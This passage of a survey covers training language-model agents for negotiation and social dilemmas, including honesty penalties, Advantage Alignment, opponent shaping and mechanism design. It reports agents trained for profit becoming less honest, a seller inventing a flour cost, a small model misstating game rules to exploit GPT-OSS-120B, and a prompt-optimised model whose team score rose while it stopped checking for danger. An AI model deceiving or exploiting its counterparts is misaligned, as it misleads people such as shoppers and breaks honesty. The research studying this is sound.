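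The effects carried over to goods costing up to $10,000, although training had used cheap ones. With partial information, the CISPO seller raised prices by 30 to 58 points in every price range. Trained buyers lowered them by 5 to 44 points, and both judges rated informed agents as less honest in every range. The jointly trained GRPO model favoured the seller by 15 points on the cheapest goods and by 4 on the most expensive.

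Unusually, the algorithm replaced the rewards in each group with their ranks before computing advantages. Suppose four negotiations earn 0, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −1.73, +0.49, +0.58 and +0.66, so training encourages every deal and small differences in price hardly matter. With ranks, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training discourages the deal worth 0.50 and strongly encourages the one worth 0.54, although its price is only slightly better.

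Without ranked rewards, training the buyer moved the price by 37 points with GRPO and 40 with CISPO, a little less than with ranking. Honesty fell by 0.30 with GRPO, nearly as much as with ranking, but by only 0.18 with CISPO, about half as much. Ranking the rewards made the agents more aggressive, but training for profit alone also lowered honesty.

### Whether a bluff is a lie

Many negotiators would not call a false reservation price dishonest. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact, but they recognize that, by convention, statements about what settlement a party would accept usually don't count as statements of material fact. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that the answer depends on whether the speaker has invited the listener's trust.

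Tests for AI negotiators have different rules about honesty. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instructs the buyer not to reveal its reservation price, which treats secrecy as normal. *PieArena* (2026) counts any false claim about one's own budget or limits as a lie, along with invented facts such as a boss's refusal. The 0–4 scale is consistent with both, since it gives silence a neutral 2 and a false claim about one's limit a 0.

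The case for allowing bluffs is strongest when both sides expect them and discount what they hear. But the uninformed models in the Edinburgh study averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity under GPT-5.2's scoring, between weighing claims and simply trusting them. A shopper talking to a store's chatbot may not know they are in a negotiation where bluffing is allowed. Some of the claims also went beyond bluffing about a limit. The bread seller made up a claim about the cost of flour to support its price, since its prompt gave the price it could get elsewhere but not what flour cost.

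### Adding honesty to the reward

In *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to sell fruit. The model received a reward of 1 if the buyer chose the item that was best for the seller, counting both the seller's profit and the buyer's satisfaction. It received a penalty of 2 if a program caught it falsely calling a fruit the best or worst in quality.

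Ten saved versions of the seller trained without the penalty made between 6 and 41 such false claims in 423 test conversations, while their counterparts trained with it made 0 or 1. But the seller also stopped making true claims of the same kind, which avoids the penalty too. One version trained without the penalty made 131 claims, 41 of them false, while its counterpart made none at all. Halving the penalty, or adding a bonus of 0.5 for such claims, gave unstable results, with some versions making no claims and others lying again. The paper doesn't report how the penalty affected sales.

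Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured the effect on the listener instead. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and another model estimates what the buyer believes about its features. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(error in beliefs at the end − error at the start) / number of seller's messages

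If a house has no garage and the buyer's estimate of the chance that it has one rises from 50% to 90%, the buyer's error grows by 0.4, even if every sentence was literally true. This measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KTO trains the model on responses labelled good or bad.

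| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, honesty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, honesty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO made the seller far less misleading, but the seller's task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40. KTO lowered the reward just as much when it trained for the task alone, and adding honesty to its objective lowered it no further. Imitation reduced misalignment without lowering the reward. Honesty may therefore reduce the reward only slightly in this task, though the results varied a lot between conversations.

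Price bargaining could be harder because revealing the truth can cost a bargainer money. A seller rewarded for making the buyer's beliefs more accurate would learn to reveal its reservation price, and the rice buyer could then insist on paying $1.01. Penalising the seller only when it makes the buyer's beliefs less accurate would let it keep its reservation price secret while still discouraging it from stating a false one.

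## Social dilemmas, where ordinary training ends in greed

In the bargaining studies, each negotiation was separate, so an agent that misled its partner never had to face that partner again. Piche and colleagues trained language models on games that last ten rounds with the same partner. Both players can do well in these games if they cooperate and punish a partner who doesn't, but ordinary reinforcement learning taught the models to play greedily.

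### Three games with the same temptation

The simplest of the three games is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. Language models' training data contains a lot about this game, so the researchers removed its name and called the actions A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each hat, book or ball is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and everyone can see all the values. Both players submit their claims at the same time. If the claims on an item add up to more than ten, the players share it in proportion to what they claimed:

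player a's share = 10 · claim of a / max(10, claim of a + claim of b)

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each hat is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob, each book is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and each ball is worth 1 to both. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books, and they split the balls evenly, each earns 105. If both claim everything, each gets half and earns 60.

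Trust-and-Split uses only ten coins but adds private values and messages. In every round, each player gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Since neither knows the other's hand, they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Each player sends one message, and then both submit their claims to the coins. The hands and claims become public after the round, so each player finds out whether the other lied.

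The pair earns the most by telling the truth and giving every coin to the player with the winning hand. That player earns 100 and the other earns 0, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always claim all ten coins, the player with the winning hand earns 50 and the other earns 5, so each averages 27.5. A player with a losing hand who claims ten coins instead of none therefore gains 5, while its partner loses 50. Training on the player's own reward takes only that player's gain into account.

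### Greedy play in every model family

Piche and colleagues applied naive multi-agent training (GRPO with a separate reward for each player) to models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All of them ended at or near the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above that level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models earned more for a while before their payoffs collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

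Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against such a player, always defecting earns 5 + 9 · 1 = 14, while always cooperating earns 30. But a model starting self-play doesn't face a reliable tit-for-tat player. Against a partner that ignores earlier moves, defecting earns more in every round, so training can eliminate cooperation before either side learns to reward it.

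The same algorithm can also produce an agent that exploits a larger model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning for the arithmetic.

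GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, accepted similar claims in a single run. More reasoning might well have caught such an obvious falsehood, but the researchers didn't test that. *SODE* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in models given no further training. Instruction-following models can be too cooperative and easy to exploit, while reasoning models may give up cooperation for a short-term gain.

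### Why adding up the rewards is not enough

Rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' rewards teaches cooperation but leaves the agents open to exploitation, as in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 49.9 each when they played together, almost the maximum of 50. When they played against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6.

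A player that followed the cooperative plan exactly would average 25 against a greedy partner, because it would get half the coins whenever it had the winning hand. The trained cooperators averaged less, so they must sometimes have claimed too little when the coins were worth more to them.

The summed reward also discourages the only punishment available, which is for a player with a losing hand to claim all the coins when its partner is greedy. The player gains 5 and the partner loses 50, so the sum falls by 45. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in small neural networks playing an earlier version of the splitting game. Agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate against greedy agents.

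### Taking account of what the other player learns

Opponent shaping lets each agent keep its own reward but trains it to consider how its actions change what the co-player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced this approach with an algorithm called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' weights and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA increases the return the agent would get after the co-player's next learning step:

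V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂

Here η is the size of that step, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to each player's weights. For small steps, this adds one term to the ordinary gradient:

∇₁V₁ + η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the co-player's weights would help the agent. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own weights affect the direction in which the co-player learns. Together, they favor policies that steer the co-player's learning in ways that help the agent. For example, if the agent punishes defection, the co-player earns more reward by learning to cooperate, which benefits the agent too.

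Foerster and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's reward against both types of learner, from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. In repeated matching pennies, where the naive learners never settled, LOLA learners almost always came to play heads and tails with equal probability.

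The prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many Nash equilibria when it repeats without a fixed end and later rewards count enough. These include both players always defecting and both playing tit-for-tat. LOLA changes which equilibrium training is likely to reach.

However, Piche and colleagues consider LOLA impractical for language models because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of weights. The matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 · 10¹⁹ entries for two models with 7 billion weights each.

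LOLA also needs to know the co-player's weights. In a game where taking coins of the other player's color hurts that player, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own color when they knew these weights. The figure fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the weights from the co-player's behavior.

### How Advantage Alignment produces reciprocity

Duque and colleagues found a cheaper way to shape a co-player. They assume that it tries to maximise its own return and that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from that action. The agent can change Q through its own later behavior. If it returns favors, cooperation becomes more valuable to the co-player, which then cooperates more often. Working out this effect leads to a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces the agent's ordinary advantage with

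A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

A¹ is the agent's advantage and A² is the co-player's. The sum covers the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, weighted toward recent ones. β sets the strength of the added term. The rest of the training stays the same, and there is no matrix of weight pairs to compute.

Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1 and the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2. Its present action costs it a little, for an advantage of −0.5, but gives the co-player an advantage of +1. The adjusted advantage is

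−0.5 + 0.9 · 1 · (0.9 · 2) = 1.12

Ordinary training would discourage this action, but Advantage Alignment encourages it. If the agent's earlier advantage was −2, the result is −0.5 − 1.62 = −2.12, so training discourages the favor more than four times as strongly as ordinary training would. The added term also changes sign if the action hurts the co-player. With the same earlier advantage of −2, an action whose advantage is −0.5 for the agent and −1 for the co-player gets +1.12, so the agent learns to punish the co-player even when this lowers its own return.

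The prisoner's dilemma shows why this resembles tit-for-tat. If both players choose at random, each averages 2.25 per round. Ignoring later rounds, the agent's advantage is 0.75 or 2.75 when the co-player cooperates, and −2.25 or −1.25 when it defects. The sign of each player's advantage therefore depends only on the other's move. The product of the two advantages is positive when the agent's present move matches the co-player's previous one, so the added term rewards copying.

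If the weight β is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, Piche and colleagues found that agents could increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers therefore used the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

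Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push players away from one, even a bad one. If two players already defect whatever the other does, the method gives them no reason to stop.

### Adapting the method to language models

At each step, the formula depends on whether earlier rounds went better than expected, and luck can distort that comparison. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player facing another greedy player earns 365 points over ten rounds if it gets the winning hand seven times, but only 185 if it gets it three times. If training compared these two games with their average, every action in the lucky game would appear 90 points better than it. The shared-seed baseline described earlier avoids this because it compares only games with the same hands.

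In about half of the games, Piche and colleagues use earlier versions of the model as opponents. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, so storing many versions takes little space. The table shows the average reward per round, from three training runs, when the researchers removed each part of the method. For comparison, always-greedy pairs earn 1, 82.5 and 27.5 in the three games, and fully cooperative pairs earn 3, 127.5 and 50.

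| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term mattered in all three games. Earlier opponents determined whether agents became cooperative or greedy in Split No-Comm, but not in the other two games. Including some earlier opponents helps keep self-play from collapsing or cycling, but it didn't produce cooperation without the alignment term.

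The shared-seed baseline was essential in Trust-and-Split, where the hands are random and the messages can take many forms, but it makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only randomness comes from the players' choices.

### Payoffs between the trained agents

The next table compares policies over eight training runs. The first number in each cell is the average reward per round of the policy named first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy players follow simple rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative player is a model trained on summed rewards, and the greedy player is a model trained on its own rewards.

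| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |

Advantage Alignment loses very little to greedy players and cooperates fairly well with itself. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, so it isn't pure tit-for-tat. In Split No-Comm, it earns 134 against them, more than the 127.5 that both would earn by cooperating fully.

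These averages show that choosing a training method is itself a game between developers. In Split No-Comm, a developer whose agents face Advantage Alignment earns 109.8 by using the same method and 86.5 by using a greedy agent. Against a greedy agent, Advantage Alignment earns 82.0 and another greedy agent earns 82.5. Each policy is therefore a best reply to itself, but Advantage Alignment is the better choice if more than about 2% of opponents use it. In Trust-and-Split, the threshold is about 10%.

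The average for each splitting game includes two training runs, out of eight, that ended at greedy payoffs. If those two runs earned exactly the greedy amount, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, much closer to full cooperation than the overall averages. Piche and colleagues link the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate replies and those used in training, which led to bad updates and malformed text.

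Prompting alone was not an adequate substitute for training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate reliably in the other two games.

### Training a new opponent against the finished agent

Like Sarkar and colleagues in Among Us, Piche and colleagues trained new opponents to beat the finished agent. These opponents used the same naive algorithm that had learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B, but here they learned to cooperate. So naive training doesn't always end in greed; it depends on whether the partner's responses make greed unprofitable.

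Cooperating in every round isn't quite an equilibrium if the players know when the game will end. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting only in the last round earns 32 points instead of 30. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with a fixed number of rounds and with a random number, so this small gain doesn't seem to have undone cooperation. A better algorithm might still exploit the agent.

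Every successful run used a Qwen2.5 model. When the researchers tried Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, and doing so might prevent the failure, but developers can't yet treat the method as ready to use.

Training also requires the other player's advantages. These are easy to compute in self-play, where one developer knows both rewards, but not when another company owns the other player. Once trained, the agent doesn't need this information.

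The language-model experiments had only two players. Duque and colleagues also trained small networks to play a seven-player game in which apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. Five copies of the trained agent played with two agents that overharvested. On a scale where random play scores 0, the five copies scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative and 0.39 for agents trained on summed rewards. The researchers selected the best of ten training runs, so this is evidence that the method can work in a larger group, but not that it usually does.

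Nor does opponent shaping have to aim at cooperation, as ShapeLLM, a method for steering opponents into exploitable play, makes clear.

### Changing the game instead of the agent

A developer can also leave the training algorithm alone and change the rules, which economists call mechanism design. Suppose both players in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a player that defects against a cooperator must pay it 3. Cooperating now earns 3 whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 − 3 = 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, the first player's expected reward is

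3p + (1 − p)(1 + q)

Its slope in p is 2 − q, which is always positive, so the policy gradient that led to defection in the original game now leads to cooperation. This doesn't require changing the algorithm or rewarding either agent for the other's success.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules using six language models without further training, each prompted to maximise its own points. Besides contracts, they tested repeated play with the same partner, reputation (public records of past behavior, with changing partners), and mediators. A mediator plays for everyone who delegates to it, for example by cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

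The table averages results over four social dilemmas, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives results for a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Rule | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.23 to 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
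| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any added rule, all the recent models nearly always defected. Sinishaw and colleagues saw more cooperation in one-shot games, but they had told each model that it was playing a copy of itself.

Selection made cooperation more common when the game was repeated, whereas naive training on a repeated game destroyed it in the Mila experiments. These results are compatible because selection only changes how common each of the six models is, and some of them already reciprocate cooperation. Training changes the policies themselves and can remove that tendency, so the last column doesn't predict what reinforcement learning would do under the same rules.

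Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of rule can support full cooperation in equilibrium, as long as players in repeated games are likely enough to play again and can see enough of the past. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium. With the contract above, for example, a player gains nothing by signing if the other refuses, so both may refuse. Contracts also need someone to observe the players' actions and enforce the payments, and the players must value the payments in similar ways.

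The agents may not need a person to write the contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents negotiate their own contracts in a game that combines trading with moving towards a goal. The contracts ranged from program code to ordinary text that needs interpretation, and they could improve cooperation beyond what agents achieved by trading alone.

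Another option is to change how much of the team's benefit each agent receives. In Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can earn 0.35 on its own task or pay a cost k to find a danger that threatens its partner. If it receives a share α of the team's benefit, which is worth 1 in total, helping pays when

α > 0.35 + k

When helping has a cost of 0.10, the agent needs more than 45% of the benefit for helping to raise its own payoff. Without training, GPT-5.6 Sol switched from selfish to helpful actions at close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013 across nine costs. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs. Changing incentives therefore has little effect on a model that already ignores them.

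Better team results don't always mean agents have started helping each other. Malenfant also used an automatic method to improve the prompts of another model, Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which the agent checked for danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most valuable-looking option was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

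A designer can also leave the payoffs unchanged and give the players more information or advice. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) trained a separate model as the designer, which adds statements to the players' prompts and sets how many messages the players exchange. They tested it in Chicken, where each player wants to hold its course while the other swerves. Trained players didn't reliably settle on who should swerve through messages alone, but they did when the trained designer was added. A public suggestion can work here because neither player gains by ignoring it if the other follows it.

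That reasoning doesn't apply to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever anyone suggests. The designer led two players to cooperate there, although one was supposed to seek the Nash equilibrium and the other the best joint result. Telling the players each other's objectives had a similar effect without the designer. But Huh and Mohapatra had trained the players partly to follow given solution concepts, so players trained only to maximise their own reward would still have a reason to defect.

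## Learning to influence or to read the other player

Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's rewards during training, which a developer often doesn't have. Two other approaches use only the agent's own rewards and both players' moves. ShapeLLM trains a language model against an opponent that is also learning, so the model can influence what the opponent learns. A team at Google trained small networks to infer what kind of player they faced from that player's moves.

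### Two time scales

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, play simple games against each other. One copy was a naive learner and the other was the shaper. Each trial had five consecutive episodes of 20 rounds each.

After each episode, PPO updates the naive learner to raise its reward per episode. The shaper's weights stay fixed until the trial ends. PPO then updates them to raise the total reward over all 100 rounds:

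J = Σₑ Σₜ r(e, t), for episodes e = 1 to 5 and rounds t = 1 to 20

The opponent learns between episodes, so this total includes the effect of the shaper's play on that learning. Suppose a trial has five 20-round episodes of a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 3 per round, defecting against a cooperator earns 4, and mutual defection earns 1. Defecting throughout the first episode earns the shaper 80 instead of 60. But if the opponent then learns to defect, the other four episodes earn only 80 combined, for a trial total of 160. Cooperating throughout would have earned 300. Real opponents learn more slowly, but the example shows why the longer horizon matters.

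The naive learner's prompt contains the payoffs and the last round's result. The shaper's prompt also includes how often each result has occurred in the trial so far, which lets the shaper detect that the opponent is changing. Each move is a single token, such as C or D, with no messages or written reasoning. The prompts list both players' payoffs, but the shaper's training uses only its own payoffs.

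### The shaper's highest payoff decides the outcome

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. The table shows average rewards per round after training. The first number in each pair is the shaper's reward, or the first learner's reward when both learners are naive.

| Game | Main payoffs | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
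|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate 3, 3; only shaper defects 4, 0; both defect 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | Faces match 1, −1; faces differ −1, 1 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | Both swerve 2, 2; only shaper goes straight 3, 1; both go straight −5, −5 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag 4, 4; only shaper hunts stag 0, 3; both hunt hare 1, 1 | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
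| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | As above, but the shaper gets 6 if both cooperate | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In every game, the shaper earned at least 98% of the highest payoff it could get in a single round. How well the opponent did depended on the game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best by defecting against a cooperator, so it learned to exploit its opponent. In the stag hunt, both players do best when they both hunt stag. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare, but every pair with a shaper hunted stag.

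Changing one number in the prisoner's dilemma turned exploitation into cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but it then cooperated while the opponent defected. The summed reward discourages punishment, as in the earlier social dilemmas, whereas with the bonus, defecting against a defector still earns more than cooperating (1 instead of 0).

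The stag hunt and chicken results are Nash equilibria, and in chicken the shaper always reached the one it preferred, but the result in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it averaged 0.10. The two averages imply that it defected in no more than about one round in 200, and each of its updates used only 100 rounds, so it was probably no longer defecting often enough to learn that defection scored higher. In matching pennies, the opponent lost more than 99% of rounds, so its moves must have been predictable.

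To test whether the shaper's extra information explained its advantage, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a running count of results within each episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 against 1.38. But when the opponent used different letters for its moves, which changed how it played at the start, the better-informed learner got 1.00 against 3.00. Extra information alone is not enough to explain the shaper's advantage. The control didn't rule out a simpler explanation in matching pennies, where the shaper's learning rate was more than twice its opponent's, and this may account for part of its success.

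Shapers also succeeded with opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent and tested it only with that opponent. A finished shaper might not be able to influence a new learner. If it has ended up defecting almost every round, it would probably teach the new learner to defect.

A newer method, DUOS, starts with a fresh policy each time. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one small network to work out how another should change after each match, using the moves and the agent's own payoffs. DUOS had the highest average score in tournaments covering four of these games and a coin-collecting game. When it trains against itself, both copies are credited with the average of their two returns, so their cooperation with each other comes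 partly from shared reward.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), the Google study, uses a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. The learning agents play half their games against each other and half against fixed players drawn at random. Each fixed player is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents are not told which opponent they face, so they have to infer its strategy from its moves.

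The researchers used two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method in which each agent maximises its own reward. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each possible action. It then chooses actions with probability

π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a))

where x is the history of the game, p is the network's prediction of its own next action, Q is the estimated return and β sets how strongly Q counts. The network then learns from the games it has played. With the mixed pool of opponents, agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other.

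The explanation depends on extortion, a way of playing that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply but gives the extortioner most of the gain. Suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 0.8 after both players cooperated, 0.3 after only the co-player defected, 0.5 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after both defected. Over a long game, the extortioner's average reward is three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does. If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner averages 1.29 and the co-player 0.43. If the co-player always defects, both end up with 0. A co-player that maximises its own reward therefore learns to cooperate on unfair terms.

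Weis and colleagues tested each link in the explanation separately:

1. **Varied opponents teach adaptation.** They trained a PPI agent only against random fixed players. Within a single game, and without any change to its weights, it worked out how its opponent played and moved to the best reply.
2. **Adaptation allows extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into unfair cooperation and took the larger share of the reward.
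3. **Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** They then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Cooperation increased within games as each agent adapted to the other's pressure, and training reinforced the change.

The example above helps explain the last step. If both players use that strategy, each player's average must be three times the other's, so both must be 0. Either player could raise its average to 0.43 by always cooperating. Mutual extortion is therefore not an equilibrium, and a player can escape it by becoming more cooperative.

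In the mixed pool, all this happens together. The fixed players keep the agents adaptable, and the learning agents put pressure on one another.

Two changes to the training made the agents defect instead. In one, the researchers told each agent whom it was facing, including the five probabilities of any fixed player. The agent no longer had to adapt during the game, so its opponents could not exploit its adaptation to extort it. In the other, they removed the fixed players, so the agents had no reason to learn to adapt to different strategies and defected against each other, as naive learners usually do.

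A2C gave less stable results in the third step. Pairs of extortioners first moved toward cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, PPI has a point at which gradient training stops changing the agents. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agents cooperate at that point.

The idea comes from *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025). Like the shaper in ShapeLLM, its agents saw several episodes in a row and could watch naive learners change. Groups that mixed these agents with naive learners came to cooperate, but groups without naive learners kept defecting. In the mixed groups, always defecting was no longer an equilibrium, because an agent could gain by extorting the naive learners. The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why LOLA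 agents cooperate when they look a few learning steps ahead but earn little when they look many steps ahead. With a long look-ahead, each agent keeps trying to extort the other.

### Which agents were language models

The learning agents in Google's experiments were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, with an internal state of 128 numbers. The experiments contained no language models, although VentureBeat reported that the technique trains "an LLM agent".

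| Study | Agents | Language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B as both shaper and naive learner | Yes, both trained |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Five-number strategies and recurrent networks | No |
| Weis and colleagues | Small recurrent networks and fixed five-number strategies | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Small networks | No |

Alexander Meulemans, a co-author of both Google papers, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect in language models with GRPO and a pool of co-players that differ in prompts, weights or policies. This is plausible because language models already adapt to what they read, but the study didn't test it.

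In the closest experiments with language models, by Piche and colleagues, adding earlier versions of the model as opponents did not produce cooperation on its own. But versions of one model may all play similarly, whereas Weis and colleagues drew their fixed players at random from all possible five-number strategies. A fair test would train a language model against a similarly wide range of opponents.

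Such a test could also check whether the model identifies its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) does this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing a prisoner's dilemma against a fixed opponent. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the paper estimates how likely the model thinks it is to be facing a particular type of opponent, such as one that always cooperates, and how likely the model is to defect. If mixed training works as the Google team expects, the model's estimated belief about its opponent should become accurate early in the game, and its estimated probability of defecting should follow that belief.

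### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may fail with others. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes this problem in fully cooperative games, where agents trained by self-play settle on arbitrary conventions that new partners don't know. It also reports that off-the-shelf coding agents got the best results so far with unseen partners in two games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. These agents were told to do well with unseen partners but received feedback only from self-play. This suggests that the problem comes partly from the objective agents are given, at least when interests don't conflict.

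Influencing or reading the other player is harder when interests conflict. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, public records of past behavior raised cooperation only modestly when partners kept changing.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 9B, without further training. The teams wrote only the code around it, which handled things like memory and planning. The final round used scenarios and partners that the teams hadn't seen.

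The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result in each scenario) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did clearly better than a simple "rational" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the development scenarios, so some of the code was probably too closely fitted to those scenarios.

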